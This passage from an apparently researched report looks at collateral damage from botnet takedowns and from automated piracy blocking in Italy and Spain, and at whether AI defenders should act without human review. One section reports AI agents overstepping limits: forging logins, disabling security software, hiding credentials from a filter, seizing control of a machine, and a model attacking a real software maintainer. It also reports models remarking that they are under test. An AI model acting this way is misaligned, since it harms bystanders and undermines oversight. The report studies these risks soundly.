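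The Swiss security site abuse.ch had been running more than 300 of the 4,000 domains as sinkholes and sending the addresses they collected to the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tells network owners about infections. The site's unnamed researcher estimated that security researchers had already sinkholed nearly 1,000 of the domains, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Angers Security Researchers With Boisterous Botnet Bust*. Other sinkhole operators said that Microsoft had taken dozens or even hundreds of their domains too.

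The takedown harmed malware victims whose internet providers would otherwise have received a warning, but it took no websites offline. iTnews' *Microsoft defends sinkholing Citadel* reports that the researcher expected Shadowserver to lose its information about several thousand infected computers. Microsoft's sinkhole would record the same computers, so the harm depended on how soon Microsoft passed the data on. Microsoft said in *Initial revelations and results of the Citadel botnet operation* (2013) that it was working to get the information to Shadowserver and other researchers "as quickly as possible". If that took a month, the malware would have stayed on those computers a month longer, though criminals would not have regained control of them.

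Microsoft had made the same mistake in 2012, when it took down Zeus, another banking botnet. It seized several hundred domains that abuse.ch had already sinkholed, according to Computerworld's *Oops. Microsoft takes down some researchers' servers along with Citadel botnet sites*. The Dutch security firm Fox-IT complained that the Zeus operation had hampered and even compromised large investigations in the United States, Europe and Asia. KrebsOnSecurity (2012) quoted Fox-IT expert Michael Sandee, who called Microsoft's action "irresponsible". The abuse.ch researcher then set up a registry where anyone planning a takedown could check whether a domain was already a sinkhole, but Microsoft still went ahead with the Citadel seizures.

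A second complaint was that Microsoft had acted on victims' computers without their consent. Citadel stopped infected machines from reaching antivirus websites. Microsoft used the malware's own configuration files to lift that block, including on computers abroad that connected to command servers in the United States. Microsoft said that the court had authorised this and that it did not change people's settings. Claudio Guarnieri, a researcher who belonged to Shadowserver, thought Microsoft should have only sinkholed the domains and notified the owners. Guarnieri warned that if everyone took the same liberty, the result would be unmanageable chaos. No reports of damaged computers followed.

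Boscovich defended the operation as very successful, but said Microsoft would work to improve its coordination with researchers. A year later, when Microsoft took over No-IP's domains, Brian Honan, the head of Ireland's computer emergency team, repeated the warning that acting alone could disrupt security companies and police who were monitoring the same criminals.

### Two takedowns that planned for innocent users

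Microsoft had already used a filter like the one it planned for No-IP, and it had worked. In September 2012 the company obtained a court order over 3322.org, a Chinese domain that offered subdomains to the public and that criminals were using to run the Nitol botnet. Microsoft's servers blocked the subdomains on its list and let lookups of the rest through. There seems to have been no outage like the one in 2014.

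That success may have made the No-IP plan look safer than it was. Both plans depended on answering every innocent lookup promptly, but the No-IP plan covered 23 domains belonging to the world's largest dynamic DNS provider. Success with one domain was little evidence that the approach would work under a much heavier load.

When the DNSChanger takedown began in November 2011, innocent people depended on the criminals' own servers. The malware had changed infected computers' settings so that they looked up every domain name through those servers, which could send them to fraudulent websites. If the FBI had simply switched the servers off, the victims would have lost access to nearly everything online without knowing why.

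So the government obtained a court order for the Internet Systems Consortium, the nonprofit that had replaced Coreflood's servers earlier that year, to run legitimate replacement servers at the same addresses. This kept victims' lookups working and gave internet providers time to find and warn them. The order ran until March 2012, and the court extended it to July because many computers still had the altered settings.

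Keeping victims online through replacement servers had drawbacks. Owners have no reason to clean a computer that works normally, and someone has to pay for the servers and run them reliably. When the replacement servers stopped in July 2012, the remaining victims could no longer look up domain names, though they had been given eight months to prepare and public advice on how to repair their settings. A takedown that replaces a service people rely on needs an end date, and somebody has to reach those people before then.

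### NetNut and other operations in 2026

No court-ordered takedown in 2025 or 2026 appears to have caused an accidental outage as large as No-IP's. The operation against the NetNut proxy network in July 2026 did disrupt a commercial service with legitimate customers, but it is harder to say who was innocent.

NetNut rented out the internet connections of household devices such as smart TVs and streaming boxes, so that a customer's traffic seemed to come from an ordinary home. Businesses use these connections, called residential proxies, to check how websites appear in other countries or to collect public data. In one week in June, Google (2026) observed 316 groups of attackers using suspected NetNut connections. Many device owners had apparently never agreed to have their connections rented out.

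On 2 July the FBI announced that it had seized hundreds of domains. Google, Lumen and Shadowserver disrupted other domains and infrastructure in separate operations, according to Qurium's *#Op NutCracker*. Google also disabled Android apps that contained NetNut's software and closed accounts that NetNut used for command and control. Qurium, a nonprofit that had investigated the network, saw active proxy traffic fall sharply as the domains were taken over.

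NetNut belongs to Alarum Technologies, which is listed on Nasdaq and in Tel Aviv. Alarum said the seizure had disrupted parts of its services, and that weekend it suspended traffic on the affected services for several days as a precaution. Calcalist's *FBI investigation into Alarum sparks stock rout and service suspension* reports that its Tel Aviv shares fell 71.3 per cent in a day. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that by 8 July the FBI's notice had also appeared on Alarum's website. Later that month, Alarum Technologies (2026) announced measures affecting about a third of its workforce, including possible dismissals and unpaid leave. It said it still did not know the exact root cause of the disruption.

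Some of these people had probably done nothing wrong. A company that used NetNut to check its advertisements abroad lost a service it had paid for. Many other brands resold the network under their own names, so some customers may not have known they depended on NetNut. Nobody seems to have published a count of the legitimate customers affected.

The comparison with No-IP has limits. No-IP's innocent users ran their own cameras and websites, and Microsoft could have spared them by removing only a short list of hostnames. NetNut's legitimate customers sent their traffic through the same household devices as the criminals did. If researchers are right that the devices' owners had not consented, any filter that kept the service running would also have let it keep using those devices without permission. Craig Labovitz of Nokia Deepfield, which monitors such networks, told journalists that most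 of the traffic on residential proxies appeared to be malicious.

Alarum called the researchers' findings inaccurate, and NetNut says it notifies users, obtains their consent and checks its customers. According to AIMultiple, Alarum said on 3 July that no government authority had formally contacted it, and no court had tested the allegations. If Alarum is right, this takedown would be a worse error than the No-IP takedown in one respect, because a business that loses its customers and a third of its staff cannot recover by getting its domains back.

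Two other operations in 2026 show how little the public may learn about side effects. The U.S. Justice Department announced the seizure of a few dozen domains belonging to SocksEscort, a proxy service that in February listed about 8,000 infected routers. In November, Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. KrebsOnSecurity reported that experts involved expected the action to cut the botnet off from more than ten million other systems, including Android-based healthcare devices. The lack of prominent reports of harm from either operation is encouraging, but most of the information came from those who carried them out, and a clinic whose device stopped working might not connect the fault with a takedown announced by Google.

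### Why so many people missed the danger

The harm at mooo.com and No-IP began with a limit of the domain name system. A registry's master file lists the servers responsible for a domain such as mooo.com, but not the subdomains that FreeDNS's users created under it, which are recorded only on FreeDNS's own servers. A registry can therefore remove or redirect the whole domain, but not a single subdomain. An order addressed to a registry thus affects every subdomain, even when the evidence precisely identifies the one involved in wrongdoing.

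Microsoft planned a filter because it understood this. But to filter a shared domain, a defender has to take over the operator's job and handle all of the operator's traffic. The defender could instead ask the operator to delete the malicious names.

Secrecy made the capacity problem worse. Without contacting No-IP, Microsoft could not ask how many queries No-IP's servers normally received or rehearse the switch with No-IP's engineers. Microsoft's fear that the criminals would move to another provider justified keeping the case secret from No-IP only if No-IP was likely to warn them.

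Microsoft had reason to doubt this, because it had misjudged an intermediary before. In 2011 it sued Dominique Piatti and the company dotFREE Group, whose domain cz.cc provided subdomains that criminals used for the Kelihos botnet. After reviewing evidence that Piatti supplied voluntarily, Microsoft (2011) said it believed neither Piatti nor the business had been involved in controlling those subdomains. Three years later it cleared Vitalwerks in nearly the same way, again because of evidence from the company it had sued.

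If the FBI believed that NetNut ran the botnet, it had a better reason for secrecy than Microsoft did, because a warning would have given NetNut time to move its servers. Microsoft accused No-IP only of carelessness, and could still have trusted the company to keep the takedown secret for a day.

The Citadel mistake was the easiest to prevent. Microsoft could have compared its list of domains with the registry of known sinkholes, which software can do in seconds. The registry may have been incomplete, and Microsoft may have worried that consulting outsiders would reveal its targets, but those risks would have been small if it had obtained the registry and made the comparison privately. It could then have left out the domains that no longer posed a threat, or asked their operators to keep sending data to Shadowserver.

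The approvals failed because each person relied on information from the previous one. The judge relied on Microsoft's lawyers for the claim that legitimate traffic would continue, and the lawyers presumably relied on engineers who had never seen No-IP's traffic. Another approver would not have helped without an independent way to check the information. None of these failures came from a lack of time, since Microsoft had eleven days between asking for the No-IP order and carrying it out, and more than a year after the Zeus complaints to change its procedures.

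Software could have supplied some of that missing information. It could have found from public records that mooo.com had thousands of unrelated users, and it could have checked 4,000 domains against a list without fatigue. But only No-IP could have provided the figure for its normal load. An AI system trained on Microsoft's case files might also have reproduced the assumption that a provider with many malicious subdomains was partly to blame for them.

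In these cases, the people who carried out the takedown were poor judges of whether it was working. Site owners exposed the mooo.com mistake, and researchers exposed the Citadel one. At No-IP, Microsoft declared the problem solved while customers were still offline. A Techdirt reader suggested finding existing No-IP subdomains through a search engine, excluding any on Microsoft's list of malicious ones, and looking up the rest. The reader concluded that the service was still broken. Microsoft could have run the same test on thousands of legitimate hostnames, from networks outside its own, before and after the switch.

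## How automatic enforcement and AI defenders have performed

Microsoft had eleven days to check its plan for No-IP's domains. The blocking of pirated football streams provides the best record of what happens when nobody checks. In Italy, internet providers must block an address or domain within 30 minutes of a report from a rights holder, such as a broadcaster. During matches in Spain, providers block addresses that the football league lists. These blocks target illegal streams rather than botnets, but they work in the same way, and a wrong one cuts off the same kinds of bystander.

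### From report to block in 30 minutes

Italy's parliament unanimously approved Law 93/2023 in July 2023, and the communications regulator, AGCOM, launched a platform called Piracy Shield the following February. *90th Minute* (Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the University of Twente, describes how the platform works. A rights holder opens a ticket listing IP addresses or domain names and attaches evidence of the illegal stream. The platform stores the evidence, but nobody at AGCOM examines it before the block takes effect. Each internet provider runs software that collects new entries from the platform and blocks them, and the providers don't assess the reports either. The law makes the rights holder fully responsible for the accuracy of its reports.

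A private company therefore chooses the target, the law gives standing authority to block it, and software carries out the block. At launch there was no way to ask for a block to be lifted.

Tickets went unreviewed even though there were few enough for people to check. Rights holders filed 3,782 between February 2024 and early June 2025, 38 per cent of them on Sundays. They filed about 20 on an average Sunday, each with around 14 names or addresses. A few trained reviewers could have compared those with a list of well-known shared services, even within half an hour.

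### Cloudflare and Google Drive

The first serious error came within a month, when a rights holder's report led providers to block one of Cloudflare's shared addresses and more than 40,000 sites became unreachable from Italy. Sommese and colleagues date the block to 1 February 2024, but TorrentFreak (2024) appears to place it in the last weekend of that month. According to the same article, AGCOM had responded to an earlier mistake by claiming that journalists had made it up.

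AGCOM may have fixed this weakness. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield* cites a source who said the platform now checks whether an address belongs to Cloudflare before blocking it, though TorrentFreak could not confirm this. Such a check takes a fraction of a second, and AGCOM could have included it from the start.

It would not have prevented the next major mistake, on 19 October 2024. At 18:56, a rights holder reported drive.usercontent.google.com, a name that supports Google Drive and YouTube. Both services were down in Italy for several hours. Some users had trouble until the following day because networks had stored the blocked result.

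The human error in both cases was reporting something that many innocent people used. Everything after that was automatic, so nobody had a chance to catch the mistake. AGCOM's commissioners disagreed about where the fault lay. The regulator's president described the platform as a work in progress, while commissioner Elisa Giomi replied that the errors did not come from defects in the reports, according to Piracy Monitor's *Italy*. Giomi, who publicly called for the platform's suspension, seems to have the better explanation. Someone will eventually submit a bad report to any system that accepts thousands of them, and software can easily check whether a domain is popular.

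### The sites nobody meant to block

AGCOM does not publish its list of blocked addresses and domains, so the Twente team had to reconstruct it, starting with a list leaked on the code-sharing site GitHub under a notice claiming that the data was random. The researchers found that the list was genuine by comparing its entries with two websites, one run by AGCOM and one by an Italian internet provider, where anyone can look up a single address or name. By 4 June 2025 the list contained 10,918 addresses, of which 98.6 per cent were still blocked, and more than 42,000 domain names.

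The researchers then looked for other websites that depended on those addresses. They searched records for about 262 million domains and scanned another 1.8 billion names taken from public logs of security certificates. They found 7,114 names that were fully or partly blocked at the time. Only 1,931 responded to a web request, and the team inspected each by hand. It found 510 sites unrelated to streaming and 617 that were related. It could not classify the other 804, many of which showed only an error or a placeholder page.

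The 510 innocent sites included those of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery. Nineteen Albanian websites shared a single blocked address. A separate search found another 665 innocent sites that the blocks had affected earlier, bringing the confirmed total to 1,175. On average, an affected domain stayed that way for about 320 days.

Blocks on just 131 addresses caused 508 of the 510 current cases, so about 1.2 per cent of the blocked addresses were cutting off at least one confirmed innocent site. That error rate is low compared with those of classifiers that sort malicious domains, but the blocks still left hundreds of sites unreachable because each address could serve many sites. The true figure is probably higher, since the team counted only sites it could reach and classify.

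Domain blocks did far less collateral damage. An internet provider, unlike a registry, can block a single hostname. Of the blocked names, 4 per cent were under ddns.net, one of No-IP's shared domains, and providers could block them without disconnecting everyone else who used it. But the study would have missed any wrongly targeted names, because it assumed that every name on the list had carried illegal streams. It could measure only the harm to a target's neighbours.

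Many victims were blocked because they took over an address after a pirate had left it. Streamers rent addresses and move on, and the hosting company gives the address to someone else. If nobody lifts the block, an accurate target can become a false positive. At least 453 addresses went onto the leasing market after Italy had blocked them, and all but two were still blocked in June 2025. A Portuguese hosting company rented one such address from the German provider Hetzner. It lost email contact with its Italian customers and asked for a replacement, without learning that Piracy Shield was the cause.

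AGCOM removed more than half of the platform's domain blocks, but it seems this was mostly to make room for new ones, because the platform could originally hold only 18,000 names. The platform also blocked an address that Telecom Italia was using to display the official notice that a site had been blocked.

Sommese and colleagues also warn that a hostile actor who gained access to the platform could request a block on critical infrastructure. A stolen login might be enough to do this, whereas the spoofing attack on Tor involved deceiving a detector. Piracy Shield has a list of protected addresses and names, but operators of essential services often don't know everything their own systems depend on.

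### AGCOM's defence

Biondi, in *Cloudflare shows it wants to stop piracy*, quotes AGCOM commissioner Massimiliano Capitanio as saying that the regulator had issued about 60,000 blocking orders and received only two complaints. AGCOM rejected one, and the other ended in a penalty for someone involved in piracy. Capitanio argued that there would be thousands of complaints if the platform were turning off whole sections of the internet.

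This is unpersuasive because the owners of blocked sites may not know what happened to them. There could be only two complaints even with 1,175 confirmed innocent sites. An Albanian shopkeeper whose site stops working in Italy may not notice, and the Portuguese company noticed but could not identify the cause. People who suspect Piracy Shield have had trouble getting information. TorrentFreak reports that AGCOM refused to give one victim of a wrongful block the data about it, citing opposition from interested parties. AGCOM later set up the look-up website, but it only helps owners who think to use it.

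Capitanio argues more convincingly that wide blocks would be less necessary if Cloudflare cooperated, because the company can disconnect a single pirate site without affecting the customers who share the site's address. He said Cloudflare had failed to act on requests concerning 23 pirate sites in February 2025, while Google worked with the authority. AGCOM fined Cloudflare more than €14 million in January 2026 for what Il Sole 24 Ore describes as a prolonged refusal to comply. Giomi voted against the fine.

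Cloudflare challenged the fine and the order behind it, arguing among other things that AGCOM had not verified the reliability of the reports. The regional administrative court for Lazio rejected its appeals in July 2026, according to Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM*. Cloudflare plans to appeal again. In a statement in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*, it objects to private parties being able to block legitimate content without government supervision. The orders are lawful for now, but that does not show how often they affect the wrong people.

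The blocks may also have reduced piracy. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* describes a University of Padua study that suggests they did. *Italy* (Pekic, 2026) reports an industry survey in which 37 per cent of Italians said they had used pirated material in 2025, fewer than in either of the two previous years. But people may be less willing to admit to piracy as fines become better known, and the survey cannot separate the effect of blocking from that of the fines.

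Sommese and colleagues found signs that streamers get around the blocks. Of 6,630 blocked names whose history they could follow, 4,039 later pointed to at least one new address that was not on the list. The platform also blocked no addresses in the newer IPv6 format, although it could. Neither finding shows how many viewers the streamers kept, since moving to another address takes time during a match.

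In January 2026 the list held more than 65,000 domain names and about 14,000 addresses, according to Neowin's *Italy hits Cloudflare with €14 million fine over Piracy Shield non-compliance*. By October it held more than 121,000 domain names and more than 20,000 addresses, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026). If 1.2 per cent of the addresses still affect innocent sites, that would now be about 240 addresses.

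### Match days in Spain

In December 2024 a commercial court in Barcelona allowed LaLiga, Spain's top football league, and a Telefónica broadcasting company to have internet providers block addresses linked to pirate streams. The league can update the list in real time without a judge approving each address, according to TechRadar's *Spain's LaLiga blocks US government's Freedom.gov portal in piracy crackdown*. LaLiga's president, Javier Tebas, reportedly said in March 2025 that it was blocking around 3,000 addresses every weekend.

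OONI, a nonprofit whose volunteers run an app that tests whether websites are reachable, measured the consequences in *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*. Using data from January to June 2026, it counted an IP address as blocked if, within an hour, more than 90 per cent of connection attempts from a Spanish network failed while almost all attempts from Germany succeeded. It then identified which of 9.2 million domains used the blocked addresses.

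The blocking affected about 554,500 domains at some point, including sites of Amnesty International, the Australian Senate, an Italian court and Australia's register for people who want to exclude themselves from gambling. During most matches, blocking 4 to 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domains at once. Cloudflare accounted for 90 per cent of the total, and 18,592 domains depended on a single address at Squarespace, a web host. Blocking an Amazon address usually affected far fewer sites, because Amazon tends to give customers their own addresses.

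These figures measure how many sites people in Spain could not reach, not how many people tried to. Many of the domains probably have few Spanish visitors. OONI began its own scans of domain records only in May, so it had to estimate which sites had used the blocked addresses in earlier months. But it probably missed some blocks, because it could detect them only on addresses its volunteers happened to test. Van der Sar notes in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks* that Cloudflare partly sponsored the research. LaLiga disputes the study's methods and says its blocks are not indiscriminate.

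Bustos (2026), in *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante*, reports that LaLiga's blocks had left Olivier Maras, a consultant in the town of Pego, without access to his business for 115 hours. In November the blocks also made the support forum of Movistar, Telefónica's internet service, unreachable, although a Telefónica company had helped obtain the court order.

LaLiga argues that it has no better option and says piracy costs Spanish clubs up to €700 million a year. Camiña (2026) reports in *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?* that the league resumed the blocks when the new season began. A 2023 discussion paper from the European Union's intellectual property office gives the league some support, accepting that blocking an address may be the only practical measure against streaming servers that use no domain name or whose hosting company refuses to help. But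 it also recommended leaving out addresses known to be shared and ending each block when the match ends. Spanish providers mostly do end their blocks soon after the final whistle, but the league's list still includes shared addresses.

No Spanish court has ruled, after a full review, on whether the damage is proportionate. On 27 November 2026, the Constitutional Court declined to hear a case brought by RootedCON, a cybersecurity association, because it lacked special constitutional significance. ADSLZone's *El Constitucional se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026) reports that the court also turned down Cloudflare's appeal. The Barcelona court had refused in March 2025 to annul its own order.

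France long used a slower method, in which the regulator Arcom verified a rights holder's report of a stream before providers blocked it for a limited time. Sommese and colleagues found few complaints about collateral damage there and think the time limits probably explain this. But Spain's blocks are also short and still affect hundreds of thousands of sites, which suggests that time limits are not enough. Arcom's check may have mattered more. France has since passed a bill to allow immediate blocking, and the results could show whether this is right.

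| | Italy | Spain | France, before the new bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target | Rights holder | LaLiga | Rights holder |
| Who checks it before the block | Nobody | Nobody, after the court's original order | The regulator |
| How long the block lasts | Until someone lifts it | About the length of the match | A limited time |
| Measured or reported harm | 1,175 confirmed innocent sites by June 2025 | About 554,500 domains affected in the first half of 2026, including some real targets | Few complaints |

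### Attackers' addresses and shared ones

Address blocking sometimes causes less damage than this. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) examined blocklists that security teams use against attackers, such as machines that try to guess passwords. Almost half the blocked addresses hosted only one domain, and fewer than 10 per cent hosted more than 100. A machine guessing passwords often has its own address, whereas a pirate site has good reason to hide its address by using a service like Cloudflare, where many sites share the same addresses.

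Those figures are six years old, and addresses have become more crowded. Researchers from Stanford and Cloudflare found that almost no domain has its own address and that some addresses serve millions of domains, as Van der Sar reports in *Growing IP Address Sharing Raises Collateral Damage Risks for Pirate Site Blocking*. The two studies count different things, and most addresses can have few domains even while most domains share a small number of addresses. A defender that blocks addresses automatically could therefore do no harm for months and then disconnect thousands of businesses with one block, and its average record would give little warning.

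A takedown system can reduce the risk by counting the domains at an address before it acts. Someone could have prevented the Italian and Spanish mistakes without sophisticated AI by deciding that addresses shared by many domains were off limits, but in Spain the league has chosen to accept the damage.

### AI systems that defend networks

Italy's Piracy Shield platform blocks what a rights holder lists, while an AI defender may find the target and choose the response itself. Developers have been working towards this for at least a decade. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs found and repaired flaws in their own software and attacked their rivals' without human help. The programs dealt only with types of software and flaw that the organisers had defined in advance.

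*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current autonomous defenders use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error, usually in a simulated network. They are good at quick tactical choices, such as changing a firewall rule or deciding how to contain an infected machine. They do worse when a decision depends on context or the network is arranged differently from those they trained on.

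These strengths and weaknesses are an awkward fit for takedowns, because a defender acting outside its own network needs context, such as whether an address belongs to a clinic or a hostname supports Google Drive. A simulation also contains only the bystanders its designers included. If it gave no penalty for disconnecting anyone else, an agent might learn to stop every simulated attack by blocking whole ranges of addresses.

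Language models have broader knowledge and can read unfamiliar records, which should help with context. The analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion is encouraging, though the AI there was interpreting logs, not taking anything down. Dotterrer and colleagues, researchers at a US Army institute, also point out that one person can launch an automated attack with little equipment, while an organisation must integrate, test and coordinate an automated defence. They base their conclusions on published work and expert discussion, not a new test. They explain where defenders are likely to fail but give no error rate for autonomous takedowns.

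A useful test to fill that gap would count both the attacks a defender stopped and the legitimate services it interrupted, including how long each service stayed down. Counting only the attacks stopped would give Piracy Shield an excellent score, because it has blocked a great many pirate streams. The test would also include shared addresses and networks new to the system.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

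In Italy and Spain, the known damage came from what people asked the software to block and from the lack of checks. A capable agent could also do something nobody asked for. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, by the AI security firm Irregular, tested this by giving AI agents routine office tasks in a simulated company. None of the instructions mentioned hacking.

In one experiment, an agent had to retrieve a document from an internal website but was denied access. Its supervising agent refused to accept this as a reason for failure. Under that pressure, the first agent found a secret key in the site's source code and used it to forge an administrator's login. In a second experiment, an agent had to download a file that turned out to be malware, and security software blocked it. The agent found an administrator's password in a local script, disabled the software and completed the download.

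In a third experiment, the user did have bad intentions and asked for a social media post containing secret credentials. One agent wrote the post and another reviewed it. The reviewer objected at first, but the writer argued that management had approved the content and that failure would cost the company money. The reviewer gave in, and together they hid the password in the text so the company's filter would not detect it.

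Irregular also describes a February 2026 case from outside the laboratory that is closer to a takedown. A coding agent trying to stop a web server ran into a login barrier, found another way to gain full control of the machine, and used it without asking. A takedown agent could meet the same kind of barrier when a hosting company refuses to switch off a server or when an order does not cover a newly discovered one. A defender acting under a court order or a contract often has no legal authority to go past that barrier.

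*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes more serious behaviour that the UK AI Security Institute observed in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test with internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often.

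Neither investigation measured how often a defensive agent would go too far. Irregular reported only that the offensive behaviour occurred in a "meaningful fraction of runs". Its agents had broad tools and instructions to find a way past errors, and the institute had turned off safeguards that would normally limit cyberattacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. An agent that can only place a ten-minute block on its owner's firewall could not do most of what these agents did.

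But defensive work shares some of the conditions that Irregular considers risky. Security agents often need wide access, their tasks are urgent, and they are supposed to keep going when an attacker obstructs them. The experiments also cast doubt on two inexpensive ways of supervising these agents. A second AI that reviews each takedown might be talked into approving it, as Irregular's reviewer was. Asking the agent itself whether an action is harmful is no safer. When the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 separately about the attack on the software project, the model often said the attack would be harmful.

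## Deciding which actions a system may take alone

Letting a system act without human approval saves time. The value of that time depends on how much harm a takedown prevents, how fast the harm grows while someone reviews the evidence, and whether the reviewer would have caught the system's mistakes.

### How much a takedown achieves

The most detailed evidence concerns booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks by subscription, starting at a few dollars a month. These attacks flood a victim's connection with traffic until it stops working. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studies a campaign against booters by the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and the Dutch police. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. The authorities seized 13 more domains on 5 May 2023. The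 British agency also ran fake booters that warned people who registered about the legal consequences.

The researchers compared the number of attacks with what earlier trends and the time of year would have predicted. Their data came from two networks of decoy servers that booters try to exploit, alerts from customers of the security company NETSCOUT, and the attack totals that booters publish to attract business. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 per cent, but the effect lasted at most about six weeks. The second had no statistically significant effect. The estimate for the first wave may be too high, because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway.

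Many seized booters were back online within days. Of the 48 in the first wave, 25 came back, after a median of 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. Most of the returning sites in the first wave kept nearly the same name but changed the domain ending. They attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than before, and 23 booters never returned, so the seizures did hurt these businesses. Attacks still recovered, probably because customers found other suppliers.

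An earlier operation shows how easily a defender could overestimate success by monitoring only the servers that booters use to amplify their attacks. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers. Traffic to the amplifying servers fell immediately, but the paper found no significant change in the traffic reaching victims or in the number of attacks. Vu and colleagues cite another study of the same operation that did find fewer attacks for a few weeks.

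Botnet takedowns have a similar record. In *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues analysed 127 billion spam messages that a decoy domain received over ten years. They estimated how 12 takedowns changed the concentration of spam-sending computers among the customers of 260 internet providers. Six takedowns reduced it in the first week, but only three showed a reduction after six weeks. The two largest lasting reductions, of 17 and 14 per cent, followed physical seizures of servers. After Microsoft's Waledac takedown, the concentration was 3.5 per cent lower. After the Virut takedown in January 2013, it fell by 22 per cent in a week, but by the sixth week it was 114 per cent higher than before the takedown.

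The takedown may not have caused that later rise, since the method finds only correlations. Spam is also a poor measure for botnets with other purposes. Coreflood stole banking details, so the amount of spam after its takedown is weak evidence of how many bank accounts the FBI protected. Still, the studies broadly show that most effects fade within weeks. Ife and colleagues found the same resilience in three malware operations that authorities targeted in 2015, where some activity moved elsewhere and some continued despite the intervention. A defender should therefore estimate the benefit of a takedown over a few weeks, because counting everything the botnet might have done over the next year would make hasty action look far more valuable than it is.

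### When minutes matter

Delay does the most damage when the harm multiplies. Suppose the number of machines infected with some malware doubles every ten minutes, and a defender who discovers it on 100 machines can stop it spreading by suspending one domain. If the defender waits an hour for approval, the malware will reach 6,400 machines, and suspending the domain will not clean the 6,300 infected during the wait.

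Stolen money can move just as fast. In *PixSim* (2026), a simulation of instant-payment fraud, criminals forwarded the money from the first account after a median of three minutes. By the time that account was frozen, most of the money had gone. When the simulated banks let every payment through, victims permanently lost about 79 per cent of the money.

Waiting for human approval matters less with booters and established botnets. If seizing a booter's domain reduces attacks for six weeks, an hour's delay loses at most about 0.1 per cent of the benefit, and a day's delay about 2.4 per cent. The booter campaign also depended on weekly monitoring and test purchases before anyone seized a domain, so an afternoon of review at the end would have made little difference. A short review would also make little difference with long-running botnets such as Sality.

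Urgency therefore depends on what the attacker is about to do. Suspending a domain is urgent if ransomware in a hospital is about to fetch instructions from it, but rarely if the domain has been sending spam for months.

Removing the reviewer may also save less time than it appears. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compared policies in a simulation based on 73 attack cases over two days. When a person reviewed every alert, the median time to contain an attack was 28.7 minutes. When a language model could isolate a machine or user by itself if its confidence was at least 0.8, the median fell to 8.9 minutes. But these medians cover only the attacks that were contained, and the automatic policy contained 17, compared with 32 under full human review, partly because the model dismissed real attacks as harmless.

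An organisation can often keep human review and shorten the wait for it. In *PixSim*, when the same number of analysts worked at every hour, about 52 per cent of alerts under one policy expired before an analyst reached them. Scheduling more analysts for the times when more alerts arrived cut this to about 2 per cent without adding working hours.

### What a human reviewer adds

People often approve what a computer proposes without checking it properly. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the software did not flag. Approving the takedown of an innocent domain is an error of commission. A reviewer who sees only proposed takedowns cannot catch threats that the software missed.

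Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most discouraging figures on human approval. Claude Code, a programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue".

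Anthropic was arguing for an automated check that it sells as part of the product, and that check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, and someone about to disconnect a hospital's domain would probably check more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that real users depend on. But the decline over a session is a reason to be wary of having one employee approve hundreds of takedowns a day.

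Legal training may not prevent cursory review. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) examined more than 33,000 warrant applications that police submitted electronically to judges in Utah. Judges approved 93 per cent at the first attempt and 98 per cent eventually. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one application in ten within a minute of opening it. Police may have learned to submit only strong applications, which could explain the high approval rate but is a weaker explanation for the speed. The researchers concluded that judges had not read many of the applications carefully or in full, though members of Utah's judiciary dispute the conclusions, according to KSL NewsRadio (2026). A signature alone is not good evidence of a thorough review, although a judge would probably spend longer on a request to redirect a botnet than on a routine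 search.

Other studies are more encouraging about experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts examined tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent). Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The bias was weak or absent when experts did work that matched their jobs. Much of the strongest evidence of bias came from paid online participants, who had little reason to check the AI's answers.

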